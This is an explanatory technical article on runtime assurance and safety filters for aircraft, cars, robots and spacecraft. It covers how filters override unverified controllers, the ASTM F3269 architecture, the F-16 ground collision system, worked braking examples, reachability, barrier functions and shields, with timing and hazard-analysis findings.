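# Runtime assurance and safety filters: how they change a controller's actions and how to record it

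## What does a safety filter do between a planner and the actuators?

In a control system, a safety filter checks each command on its way to the machinery and changes any that would lead to danger. Engineers use these filters on aircraft, cars, robots and spacecraft, mostly when the main controller is a person or is too complex to prove safe in advance. The filters are part of a wider practice called runtime assurance, which keeps a system safe by monitoring it as it runs and overriding an unverified controller.

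### The control loop and the filter's place in it

Machines of this kind work in a loop. Sensors measure the machine and its surroundings. A planner picks a course of action, such as a path across a room or a lane change, and a controller turns that plan and the latest measurements into commands. Actuators (motors, brakes, thrusters, the moving surfaces on a wing) carry out the commands, and the sensors measure the result. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn, notes that a single model can perform several of these functions. The planner and controller are therefore often hard to separate, but it makes little difference to the filter which of them produced the command.

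*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) defines the state as the variables needed to describe the machine and its environment and to predict what they will do next. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are enough. An action, which control engineers call a "control input", is whatever the machine can adjust immediately, within the limits of its actuators. A control cycle is one pass around the loop, and a robot may complete many each second.

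The filter sits at the last step before the actuators. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a long tutorial on the subject, treat it as a mathematical function. Two things go in: the current state x, and the proposed action u_des, which is the command the controller would send if nothing stood in the way. One thing comes out, the applied action u_act, which the actuators receive:

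u_act = filter(x, u_des)

A safety filter must keep the system within its safety constraints and, within that limit, keep the action sent to the actuators (u_act) as close as possible to the planner's proposed action (u_des). Designers usually measure closeness by the size of the difference between the two actions, although they can also add up the deviation over time. When the proposed action is safe, the filter passes it through unchanged. An intervention is a cycle in which the filter causes the two actions to differ.

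The filter does not use the controller's inner workings as an input, so the same filter can work with a neural network, a conventional autopilot or a human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a filter overrode a human. A student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

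The second aim causes most of the design difficulty. A robot that never moves will never hit anything, but Hsu and colleagues note that it may not satisfy some customers. They also recall early self-driving prototypes that failed to merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead.

### Why filter a controller instead of verifying it?

Verifying a system means showing that it meets its requirements. In commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" at a probability of 10⁻⁹, about one in a billion flight hours, and developers must show that the safety constraints hold under any failure more likely than that. Controllers trained on data are hard to verify to this standard. Researchers have verified some neural network controllers outright, but Hobbs and colleagues find that these systems are often too complex, and change too much over time, for a rigorous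 guarantee.

With a safety filter, engineers verify the filter and whatever it depends on instead of verifying the controller. The controller can be as complicated as the task demands. The verification work does not grow with the controller's complexity, and engineers don't have to repeat it after each retraining or software update.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the logic with a program that sorts a list. Suppose a programmer can prove that a slow method, such as bubble sort, is correct, but cannot prove it for a faster one. The programmer runs the fast method inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or alter any. A timer runs alongside, and a quick check then tests whether the output is in order. If the output is sorted and arrived on time, the system uses it; otherwise, the system uses bubble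 sort. The combination is provably correct whatever the fast method contains.

In physical control, there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is the right one, so Sha tests its consequence. If the command would leave the machine in a state that a simple, trusted controller can still stabilise, the system lets it through, even if it is not the right one. If the command might lead to instability, the system rejects it. His real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should fly the aircraft only within the region that the secondary controller can handle.

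Hsu and colleagues describe a "perfect" safety filter, which overrides an action only if it would make safety impossible to guarantee. With this filter, a controller designed without considering safety can in principle perform as well as the best controller that respects the safety rule. But they add that no tractable method produces such a filter for most robots of practical interest. Real filters restrict the controller more than a perfect filter would, so that engineers can compute them.

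Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance should raise confidence in a system's safety, "not provide a substitute for having some level of confidence" in the controller itself. This is compatible with their formal claim that an assured filter keeps the entire system safe for all time, regardless of the controller, because that claim concerns a mathematical model of the machine and covers only the constraints that someone thought to write down. The guarantee lapses where the real machine departs far from the model. The more often a controller proposes dangerous actions, the more often safety depends on the model and the constraints being right.

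A runtime assurance architecture keeps a learned component's surprises from affecting system safety only to the extent that its monitors, the parts that judge whether a state or action is safe, catch them in time. Industry material can be less careful about this condition. Collins Aerospace's slide deck *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) says that a learned component may still contain surprises but that the architecture keeps them from affecting system safety.

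A filter adds expense, complexity, more hardware and software that can fail, and another attack surface. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one where a simple controller meets the requirements or where engineers can exhaustively verify the main controller.

### A car, a wall and a safety margin

A small example, also used by Hobbs and colleagues, makes "safe" precise. A car drives straight towards a wall at position 0. It approaches from the negative side, so a position of x1 = −2 means it is two metres from the wall. Its speed towards the wall is x2, in metres per second. The only action is the acceleration u, which ranges from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle), in metres per second squared. Position changes at the rate x2 and speed changes at the rate u. Control engineers call this system a double integrator, and it also describes a spacecraft drifting towards a dock.

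The safety rule is that the car must not go past 0. The constraint set contains the states that break no rule at this moment, which here are all states with x1 ≤ 0.

The safe set contains only the states from which some choice of permitted actions keeps the system inside the constraint set for all later time. It excludes a car heading for the wall at 100 miles per hour from two feet away. That car is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash.

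To find its boundary, consider the best the car can do, which is to brake fully at 1 m/s². From speed x2 it comes to rest after x2 seconds. Its average speed over that time is x2/2, so it covers x2²/2 metres, and it has −x1 metres available. It can stop in time exactly when

x2²/2 ≤ −x1.

Doubling both sides and moving everything to one side gives −2·x1 − x2² ≥ 0. The left-hand side is the safety margin:

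h = −2·x1 − x2² (for x2 above 0)

The margin h is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside it. If the car is standing still or backing away, braking distance doesn't matter and h is −x1. The two formulas do not meet smoothly at standstill, but this doesn't affect the test because only the sign of h determines whether a state is safe.

If x1 = −2 and x2 = 1.5, then h = 4 − 2.25 = 1.75. Under full braking, the car travels 1.125 metres and stops 0.875 metres short of the wall, which is half of h. At the same position with a speed of 2 m/s, h is exactly 0. The car can stop only if it brakes fully from this instant, so the filter can allow only full braking. At 2.5 m/s, h = −2.25. The car is still two metres from the wall and has broken no rule, but even under full braking it will hit the wall one second later at 1.5 m/s.

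Full braking keeps the margin h constant, because the fall in speed exactly offsets the road the car uses up. At 1.5 m/s, coasting reduces h by 3 per second and full throttle reduces it by 6 per second. A car that starts in the safe set and brakes fully therefore never leaves it, and control theorists call a set with this property invariant. Checking that the car is in the set now is thus enough to establish that full braking will keep it there.

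The guarantee holds for the model, which assumes that the sensors report position and speed exactly and that the brakes act at once and always deliver 1 m/s². If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only half of that, a car at x1 = −2 and x2 = 1.5 needs 2.25 metres to stop but has only 2. It hits the wall even though the computed margin is still 1.75.

### Where the idea came from

One approach to runtime assurance began as a way to upgrade controllers safely. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998) describes software that lets engineers introduce a new controller while the plant keeps running. Seto, Krogh and colleagues demonstrated it on a vapour deposition process from semiconductor manufacturing. Sha, one of the co-authors, published the general principle in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha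 supervised, describes the result as a way of combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

*Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, another set of slides, traces the work from that group, then at Carnegie Mellon University, to a programme funded by the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The laboratory's 2013 report, *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues), helped to settle the name "run-time assurance", which Aiello and colleagues had already used in the title of a 2010 paper on flight control. The standards body ASTM later published a standard practice for bounding the flight of unmanned aircraft that contain "complex functions", a phrase that Collins Aerospace interprets as covering learned components.

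Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, also use safety filters, which they call shields. A shield sits between the learner and the machine. The safety problem starts in training, because the learner has to try actions to discover what they do, and on a physical robot some of those actions break things. Another remedy is to subtract reward for unsafe behaviour, but this does not guarantee safety once the robot is in operation.

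By 2026, the proposed action may come from a vision-language-action policy, a pretrained model that turns camera images and a natural-language instruction into robot movements. Gao and colleagues argue that better models alone do not make such a robot reliable, and they devote a chapter to constraints, monitoring, recovery and human takeover. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews learned models that predict the consequences of actions. It presents shielding as the representative defence for the stage at which a decision becomes a physical command.

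### Names for the same things

Hobbs and colleagues observe that people in many fields have reinvented the device independently, so the terminology varies. The spelling varies too. Their preprint has "Run Time Assurance", while Castrejon (2023), in *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*, gives the title of the magazine version with "Runtime".

| Term | Other names in the literature |
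|---|---|
| Runtime assurance | run time assurance, RTA, safety filtering, active safety, sandboxing |
| Safety filter | RTA mechanism, shield |
| Controller (the one under supervision) | primary, advanced, nominal, complex or unverified controller; task policy |
| Proposed action, u_des | desired input, candidate control |
| Applied action, u_act | actual input, assured input |
| Recovery controller | backup, safety or verified controller; fallback policy |
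| Constraint set | allowable set; everything outside the failure set |
| Safe set, at its largest | viability kernel, maximal safe set |

Some authors also call the recovery controller a "reversionary controller", but Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between the two. A recovery controller gets the machine out of danger and hands control back as soon as it can. A reversionary controller takes over from a primary controller that has misbehaved and finishes the job itself, usually less well.

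## What are the parts of a runtime assurance system, and what must each guarantee?

Aviation engineers share a set of names for the parts. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269-21, describes a system built around one unverified function, with four kinds of verified component to keep it within bounds. ASTM developed the standard for unmanned aircraft, though it may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft and to ground systems. It replaced a 2017 edition, and a marked-up copy under the older title, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), shows the changes. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the reasoning behind the 2021 edition, but it describes a draft, and the published wording differs in places.

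### The five parts

| Part | What it does | What it must guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Proposes the action | Nothing |
| Input manager | Validates incoming data and passes it on | The other parts receive data they can rely on |
| Safety monitor | Looks for misbehaviour and selects whose command to apply | It detects danger while recovery is still possible, and selects exactly one source |
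| Switch | Sends the selected command to the machine | No other command gets through |
| Recovery function | Supplies commands that keep the machine safe | It works wherever the monitor may call on it |

ASTM calls any hardware or software a complex function, even if it is simple, when it has not gone through accepted aviation design processes. This includes learned controllers, but also a car part with a long service record if its maker cannot supply the evidence that aviation authorities expect. A human can also serve as the complex function or, like a safety pilot in flight tests, as the recovery function.

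The other four parts must be "assured", meaning there is enough evidence that their developers worked with acceptable rigour. These parts must not rely directly on unassured data, so the input manager has to check it first. In the draft, the complex function's output went straight to the monitor and the switch. Nagarajan and colleagues report that the working group was still debating whether to route that output through the input manager, which would check it without changing it.

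A monitor can watch the machine, the complex function or both. Watching only the machine requires no access to the controller, but a monitor that also checks the proposed action can catch a bad command before it has any effect.

F3269 describes a switching filter, which applies either the proposed action or a complete replacement. In a projection filter, which applies the permitted action closest to the proposed one, a single calculation replaces the separate monitor, switch and recovery function, so engineers have to verify that calculation as a whole.

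### One command through the system

Suppose the filter on the car approaching a wall runs ten times a second, and each command stays in force until the next cycle. The controller proposes full throttle every cycle. The car starts two metres from the wall at 1.5 m/s, with a safety margin h of 1.75. After two cycles of full throttle, it is 1.68 metres from the wall and moving at 1.7 m/s.

The input manager receives the new position and speed. It can check them for what ASTM calls dynamic consistency by comparing separately measured quantities with a known model of how the machine behaves. The car has moved 16.5 centimetres in a tenth of a second, which fits a speed that rose from 1.6 to 1.7 m/s, so the input manager passes the readings to the monitor.

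The monitor computes h = 2 × 1.68 − 1.7² = 0.47. This margin is positive, so full braking can still prevent a crash. But another cycle of full throttle would reduce h by 0.4·x2 + 0.02, where x2 is the speed. At 1.7 m/s the reduction is 0.70, so h would fall to −0.23 and a crash would be unavoidable. The monitor therefore has to act now, while h is still positive.

ASTM distinguishes two limits, either of which may be fixed or vary during operation. A predefined bound is a limit that the system must not cross, and crossing it counts as a failure of the runtime assurance system. In this example, the bound is the wall. The safety monitor trigger threshold is an earlier limit, derived from the bound, at which the monitor changes the source of the command. Here the threshold is h = 0.4·x2 + 0.02, so it rises with speed.

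The monitor selects the recovery function, which commands full braking. The switch sends that command to the brakes and blocks the throttle command. The proposed action is u_des = 1 and the applied action is u_act = −1. If the braking continues, the car stops 23.5 centimetres from the wall.

### Assurance level and coverage

The evidence needed for the four assured parts depends on what could happen if they failed. Nagarajan and colleagues say the parts that bound a complex function must meet the assurance level that the function's job would otherwise require. If an autopilot's job calls for level A, the most demanding level in civil aviation, the input manager, monitor, switch and recovery function all need level A. Without this rule, a developer could avoid proving a critical autopilot safe by attaching an equally unproven filter.

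The scope clause of the published ASTM standard is less specific. It requires the parts to meet the level "dictated by a safety assessment process", but does not tie the filter's level to that of the function it bounds. The result will often be the same, because such an assessment starts from the consequences of failure.

Good evidence for each part is not enough if the parts do not work in the conditions the machine will meet. Designers start by describing where they want the complex function to operate, in terms such as speed, control authority, field of view or sensor range. At every operating point, two conditions must then hold:

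- a monitor can detect misbehaviour and trigger a suitable recovery function;
- a recovery function can keep the machine in a safe state.

Where a monitor or recovery function is missing, the designers must build one or forbid operation there. For example, a monitor that depends on a daylight camera cannot cover operation at night. The recovery function may perform worse than the complex function, for instance by abandoning the mission, but it must be safe throughout the complex function's permitted range.

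The published edition keeps this idea and defines coverage as the region where monitor coverage and recovery coverage overlap. Monitor coverage is the combined reach of all the monitors, and recovery coverage is the combined reach of all the recovery functions. By itself, this definition would count a point as covered even if the only monitor that works there triggers a recovery function that does not. The word "suitable" in Nagarajan and colleagues' version excludes such points.

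### Several monitors, one output

A safety monitor may contain several smaller monitors, each checking for a different danger and recommending its own recovery. These recommendations can conflict, for example when a terrain monitor recommends a climb while a traffic monitor recommends a descent. The safety monitor must resolve the conflict and send the switch one unambiguous selection. Designers must supply clear priority logic for this, although the draft did not prescribe any in particular.

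The 2017 edition advised designers to consider the state of the aircraft, the outcome of each recovery and how long each would take. Nagarajan and colleagues still list arbitration between monitors as a problem needing more research. With a fixed ranking, for example, the system can select a recovery that steers the aircraft away from one danger and into another.

### Handing control back

The draft's definition of the safety monitor covered only the switch to a recovery function, and the published one adds the switch back to the complex function. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two ways of switching back. An unlatched filter returns control as soon as the condition that triggered it clears. A latched filter keeps control until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time passing, the machine reaching a particular state, or a human operator deciding to return control.

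In the car example, full braking keeps h at 0.47 while the trigger threshold falls with the car's speed. After six cycles of braking, the speed is 1.1 m/s and the threshold is 0.46, so an unlatched filter returns control to the controller, which applies full throttle for one cycle. The filter then brakes again, and the car stops 0.5 centimetres from the wall. A filter that latches until the car is at rest stops it 23.5 centimetres from the wall, with one intervention episode instead of two.

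Frequent switching back and forth, called chattering, can wear out actuators and give passengers a rough ride. Designers can reduce it with hysteresis, which means setting the condition for release further from danger than the condition for takeover. A latch can reduce it further, but the filter then has to remember whether it has already taken over. The current state and the proposed action are then no longer enough to reconstruct the filter's decision.

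Some recoveries never return control to the complex function. In a cargo drone project at the German Aerospace Center, the filter ends the flight if the aircraft crosses a geofence (a virtual boundary), so that it cannot fly over a populated area. The 2017 edition of F3269 called such recoveries terminal. It also warned that repeated recoveries during one mission may mean the complex function is not working properly, which is a reason to limit how many times the system hands control back.

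### Timing

The car example left out the time the filter needs to calculate. If the throttle stays open during the filter's calculation on the third cycle, a braking command more than 68 milliseconds late cannot prevent the crash. The 2017 edition divided the delay into the time to process sensor data, the time for the monitor and switch to act, and the time for the recovery function to begin its manoeuvre. Designers then added the time the manoeuvre takes and set the trigger threshold early enough to allow for the total.

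Computing quickly enough is harder on spacecraft because processors that withstand radiation tend to be slower than ordinary ones. In *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) timed a neural-network controller and several projection filters on three commercial boards and one radiation-tolerant processor. In the task they studied, one spacecraft flies around another to inspect it. They estimated that the control system would need to run at most ten times a second, which allows 100 milliseconds per cycle.

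Their "explicit" filter uses a safety margin that engineers worked out in advance. The "implicit" filter simulates the recovery manoeuvre on board in every cycle. The "discrete" filter checks where the spacecraft will be one time step later, which requires a slower kind of solver. The longest times they observed for the filter alone, in milliseconds, were:

| Filter | Commercial boards, safe states | Commercial boards, possibly unsafe states | Radiation-tolerant processor |
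|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 13.2 | 147.7 | 0.4 |
| Implicit | 27.6 | 542.7 | 9.2 |
| Discrete | 173.4 | 578.7 | 60,000 |

The last figure is the point at which the experimenters stopped the solver. Dunlap and colleagues conclude that everything except the discrete filter can run at ten cycles a second. Their data support this for the radiation-tolerant processor and for safe states. But on the commercial boards, for states that might lie outside the safe set, the other two filters each exceeded the 100 milliseconds this rate allows at least once.

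The 542.7 figure may be an error in the published data, because that run's typical time of 35 milliseconds matches the discrete filter's on the same board and is about four times the implicit filter's time in safe states. The 147.7 figure looks like a rare outlier in a run that averaged 4.5 milliseconds. A rare delay still matters if it falls in the cycle when the machine needs to brake. The longest possible time may also exceed the longest time measured in a test, and Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unknown.

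### The F-16's ground collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which is in use by pilots, has most of these features, with the pilot in place of the complex function. The system predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery and compares it with stored terrain data plus a buffer. If the path meets the buffered terrain, the system takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It is latched, so it holds the manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground.

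The F-16 system always uses this one manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre in advance, that it needs little computing power, and that pilots trust it because it matches their training. A related system for avoiding other aircraft chooses among nine manoeuvres. When several manoeuvres are available, a common approach is to wait until only one would still work and then use it.

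Auto GCAS had been on F-16s for less than two years when it saved the unconscious student pilot in May 2016. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed the student to recover as the jet passed 12,500 feet, and again at 11,000 and 9,000. An automatic voice in the cockpit called "altitude, altitude" just above 11,000 feet and later "pull up". The student could not respond to the radio calls or the voice warnings. Auto GCAS began its recovery at about the time of the third radio call.

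Its designers ranked "prevent collisions" third among their requirements, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". Under "do no harm", the system must not activate during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, at an excessively high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Under "do not interfere", it must not activate during landing. These rules deliberately leave gaps in coverage where the aircraft could hit the ground.

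Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to acceptance. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers therefore treated an activation as a nuisance if more than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid the ground. Pilots can interrupt a manoeuvre, start one themselves, choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, or turn the system off, an option that helped to win their trust.

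The requirements also cover records: "The system shall record data about each automatic recovery maneuver activation." This appears under "do not interfere", next to a requirement to tell the pilot when a manoeuvre starts and ends. It applies only when the system acts, so if Auto GCAS failed to activate before a crash, this requirement would not by itself produce a record of what the monitor had computed.

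### Is the filter independent of the controller?

A runtime assurance filter designed to be independent of the primary controller will not necessarily fail independently of it. Descriptions of runtime assurance often call the filter independent. For example, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes its filter as "completely independent of the primary control structure", which is true of the design.

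A common-cause failure is a single fault that defeats two safeguards at once. Suppose a controller proposes a fatal action once in a thousand hours and the filter fails to stop one in a million of these actions. If the failures are independent, a crash occurs about once in a billion hours, which is the standard for "extremely improbable". Now suppose that once in 100,000 hours a faulty sensor leads the controller to propose a fatal action and the filter to approve it. Crashes then happen at least that often, however good the filter is otherwise.

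Suppose the position sensor in the car example overstates the distance to the wall by one metre. On the third cycle, the filter computes a margin of 2.47 instead of 0.47 and passes the throttle command. The controller uses the same reading, so it has no basis for slowing down either. The input manager's consistency check does not detect the error because every position is off by the same metre, which leaves the distance travelled between readings correct. The filter then brakes too late to stop the car before the wall.

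Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues' own design has this weakness. They analysed a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft, while a projection filter prevents collisions and keeps the wingman inside a geofence. The network, the filter, a separate envelope monitor, the data recorder and the crew all receive the same reports of both aircraft's positions. They therefore list an incorrect state estimate as one way the network and filter could together cause a loss of separation or a geofence breach.

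Separate sensing is the most direct remedy. In the flight test, the safety pilot can look out of the window and compare the view with the instruments. An unmanned aircraft needs a second sensor, preferably of a different kind, since two identical sensors can fail in the same conditions. Map data also needs an independent check. An F-16 pilot in daylight can see a hill that is missing from Auto GCAS's terrain data, but an automated planner that uses the same data as its filter cannot detect it.

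Consistency checks require fewer resources because they reuse data the machine already collects. They catch impossible values, sudden jumps and disagreements between sensors, but they can miss a steady, plausible error, as the car example shows.

Integrity monitoring checks whether the components themselves are working, for example by looking for a regular "heartbeat" signal from each. The F-16's Auto GCAS needs this check because a failed navigation system could otherwise lead the aircraft to roll upside down and pull towards the ground. If the check finds a fault, Auto GCAS stays inactive and leaves the pilot in control. An unmanned aircraft has no pilot to take over, so its designers need a recovery function that works without the failed component, or the coverage rule does not hold.

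The filter and controller can also affect each other through timing. On the commercial boards, Dunlap and colleagues found that their filters ran faster with a trained network than with random actions, which they attribute to the network outputting safe actions more often. If so, a controller that starts outputting unsafe actions more often will also slow down the filter that has to correct them.

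### What the hazard analysis found

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues used a method called Systems Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts draw every signal that passes between the parts of a system, then consider what would happen if each signal were wrong, missing, too early, too late, or too long or short. The method can therefore find dangers that arise when every component works as designed. For the filter's output, the analysis identified these problems among others:

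- The network sends no command. The filter should use the last one it received, or hold the current manoeuvre if there was none.
- The filter sends speed in feet per second to a component that expects knots.
- The calculation overruns its time slot, or the clocks of the filter and the next component drift apart.
- No safe command exists. The filter should alert the pilot.
- Someone switches the filter off and then on again when the aircraft is already too close to the other aircraft or outside the geofence.

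Most of these problems involve units, clocks, settings and handovers rather than the neural network, so they would arise with a conventional autopilot too. Proving the filter's mathematics correct would not rule them out.

The analysis also shows how layers of protection depend on one another. The test aircraft has an envelope monitor that gives control to the safety pilot if the aircraft exceeds set limits on speed, attitude or structural load. The filter's evasive manoeuvres must stay within those limits, or the monitor will end the test. The filter also does not account for the turbulent wake behind the lead aircraft, so it could steer the wingman into the wake while avoiding a collision. The analysis leaves that danger to the safety pilot and requires the crew to know what the filter does not cover.

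In the analysis, data loss is itself a hazard because the purpose of the flight is to collect data. The filter must send a recorder its inputs, its outputs and whether it is active. It may not have enough time in a cycle for both its safety calculation and its recording, so engineers must check the timing on the real hardware. The system must alert the crew if it cannot record.

The paper describes its requirements as work in progress, and its analysis does not estimate how likely any of these failures is. The analysis's list of "common cause scenarios" can also mislead, because it contains conditions that could lead to a hazard, such as loss of GPS, but does not identify which would make the controller and the filter fail together.

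## How does the filter decide that a proposed action is unsafe?

A monitor has to judge an action by the states it leads to. For the car and the wall, a one-line formula identifies the states from which full braking can still prevent a collision, but most machines have no such formula. Designers can instead compute the safe set numerically in advance, simulate the recovery manoeuvre in every control cycle, or limit how fast the safety margin may shrink. If the machine chooses among a few discrete actions, designers can work out beforehand which ones to allow in each state.

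### A safe set computed in advance

When the safe set is precomputed, the monitor predicts the state at the end of the cycle and checks whether it lies in the set. Suppose the car is at x1 = −2 with x2 = 1.5, and the controller proposes an acceleration of +0.5 for 0.1 seconds. The car would then be at −1.85, moving at 1.55 m/s, with a margin of h = 1.29. The margin is positive, so the monitor accepts the action.

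This check needs little computing power, but finding the set is hard. One method uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that keeps falling while a given controller runs. If the quantity starts below some level, it stays below it, so the states under that level form a safe set, provided none of them breaks a rule.

Hobbs and colleagues apply this to a weight on a damped spring, whose position and speed must both stay between −1 and 1. The constraint set is a square, and their function gives an ellipse that covers about 69% of it. The weight would also stay within its limits from some states outside the ellipse, but the monitor rejects them all. In practice, the recovery controller should take over slightly early, when the margin falls to a small positive buffer. The tutorial prints this test with the inequality reversed, so anyone copying it should check the direction.

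Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the largest safe set, apart from numerical error. It uses a function g(x) that measures how far the machine currently is from breaking a rule. For the car, g is the distance to the wall, −x1. The value function V(x) is the smallest value g will ever reach if the controller acts as well as possible and disturbances act as badly as possible. A state is safe if V is zero or more. For the car at x1 = −2 and x2 = 1.5, with no disturbance, V is 0.875 because full braking stops the car at that distance from the wall.

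A computer finds V by working backwards from a time horizon H, where it sets V equal to g. In Hsu and colleagues' notation, each earlier step is

V_k(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V_{k+1}(f(x, u, d)) }

Here u is the action, d is the disturbance and f gives the next state. The value of a state is the smaller of its present distance from failure and the worst distance still to come. The computer repeats the step until the values stop changing. The mathematics comes from pursuit games, which Rufus Isaacs studied at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. In this case, the disturbance is the pursuer and failure is capture.

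A filter would be "perfect" in Hsu and colleagues' sense if its monitor accepted an action only when V stays at or above zero for every disturbance. But V becomes harder to compute as the number of state variables grows, because the computer usually stores V on a grid and each extra variable multiplies the number of grid points. With 100 points per variable, the car needs 10,000 points and a six-variable machine needs a trillion. Two aircraft at the same height, each with a position and velocity in two dimensions, need eight variables and 10¹⁶ points. In 2023, Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous variables. Researchers try to exceed this limit by splitting the system into smaller ones, using special hardware, or approximating V with a neural network.

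### Simulating the recovery

A look-ahead monitor does not need a map of the whole safe set, because it tests only the state that the proposed action would lead to. In each cycle, it:

1. predicts the state after one cycle of the proposed action;
2. simulates the recovery controller from that state;
3. accepts the action if the simulated path breaks no rule and ends in a terminal set, a small set of states already known to be safe.

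For the car, the recovery is full braking, and the terminal set is all states in which the car is stopped and has not passed the wall. From x1 = −2 and x2 = 1.5, the proposed action of +0.5 takes the car to −1.85 at 1.55 m/s. Braking from there takes another 1.20 metres, so the car stops near −0.65, before the wall, and the filter allows the action.

Suppose the car is at x1 = −1 with x2 = 1.4. The same action would take it to −0.86 at 1.45 m/s. It would then need 1.05 metres to stop and end near +0.19, past the wall, so the action fails the check. The filter must brake immediately, which stops the car two centimetres short of the wall.

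The monitor only needs to simulate until the machine reaches the terminal set, because the machine can stay there safely indefinitely. Aeroplanes cannot stop in mid-air, so their designers can use a loitering circle as the terminal set. For a spacecraft, they can use an orbit that it follows with its engines off.

When an action fails the check, the filter can fall back on the recovery it checked in the previous cycle. The guarantee therefore holds from one cycle to the next, provided the machine starts in a state with a verified recovery. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this works even if an unverified program, such as a neural network, proposes the recoveries. If the program finds no new recovery, the machine follows the last one that passed.

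A look-ahead, such as the one in the F-16's ground collision system, is also easier to adapt to changing surroundings, since engineers only need to update the simulation instead of recomputing the safe set. But prediction errors grow with the length of the simulation. If the recovery manoeuvre is poor or the terminal set is small, the monitor also rejects actions that a better recovery would have made safe.

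### Limiting how fast the margin may shrink

A barrier condition tests the rate at which an action would change the safety margin. The margin may shrink quickly when it is large, but it must not shrink at all when it reaches zero. In its simplest form, the condition is

rate of change of h ≥ −k·h

where k is a positive number that the designer chooses. For the car moving towards the wall, h shrinks at 2·x2·(1 + u) per second, so the monitor accepts an action if 2·x2·(1 + u) ≤ k·h.

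At x1 = −2 and x2 = 1.5, an acceleration of +0.5 shrinks the margin at 4.5 per second. The margin is 1.75, so k = 3 allows a rate of up to 5.25 and the action passes. With k = 1 the limit is 1.75 and the action fails, even though the look-ahead showed that the car could still stop 65 centimetres from the wall. A higher k makes the filter act later and more abruptly. At x1 = −1 and x2 = 1.4, the margin is only 0.04 and the action fails with either value of k.

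The margin's rate of change must depend directly on the action. The distance to the wall alone would not work as a margin, because it shrinks at x2 metres per second whether the car is braking or accelerating, so the test would give the same result for both. Every safe state must also have at least one permitted action. For the car, that action is full braking, which keeps h constant. A margin that meets these requirements is called a control barrier function. Hsu and colleagues find no general method for constructing one for complex robots, although the Hamilton-Jacobi value function qualifies wherever it is smooth. The test is still popular because a projection filter can use it to calculate a replacement action.

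### Shields for discrete actions

Some machines choose from a short list of actions, such as which way to move on a warehouse floor. Engineers can write rules for them in temporal logic, a formal language that gives exact meanings to words such as "always", "until" and "eventually". One such rule is "always, the robot is at its charger or has charge left". A program can then turn the rule into a shield.

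Suppose moving one cell or waiting one turn uses one unit of charge. The program lists every state, which is a combination of distance from the charger and remaining charge, and deletes those that break the rule. It then deletes every state in which all actions lead to a deleted state, such as being two cells away with one unit left. It repeats this step until no more states can be deleted. In the remaining states, the robot has at least as many units of charge as the number of cells it must move to reach the charger.

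In operation, the shield allows only actions that lead to a remaining state. A robot three cells from the charger with four units left may wait or head back, but it may not move further away, because it would then be four cells away with three units left. If an action can have several outcomes, all of them must be remaining states.

Rules can also depend on history, for example "after an alarm, move no further from the charger until someone resets the alarm". The program then adds to the state a record of whether an alarm is active. Each addition multiplies the number of states, as extra variables do on a Hamilton-Jacobi grid. A shield cannot enforce "eventually deliver the parcel" just by blocking actions, because a robot can postpone delivery forever without any single move breaking the rule.

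### Safe now, stuck later

A monitor that checked only the car's next position would have accepted the action that failed the look-ahead, because the car is still 86 centimetres from the wall at the end of the cycle. The other monitors avoid this mistake because they check whether the car can still be kept safe after the action.

Robots controlled by vision-language-action policies can get stuck in another way. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, define a "safe dead end" as an action that passes the immediate safety check but leaves the policy with no chance of finishing its task safely. For each action, they define a "feasible-future mass". In its simplest form, this is the probability that the policy will go on to complete the task within its safety limits. The general form, written Z, also weights each successful future by its reward and safety cost.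 The ideal score for an action a is

S(a) = log(policy's probability of a) + immediate reward − immediate cost + log Z(a)

with adjustable weights on the reward and cost. If Z is zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, so the action ranks last however strongly the policy favours it.

This test differs from membership of the safe set, which requires only that some controller could keep the machine safe. A robot standing still in a corner may be safe and still have a Z of zero because its policy will never get it out, though another controller might.

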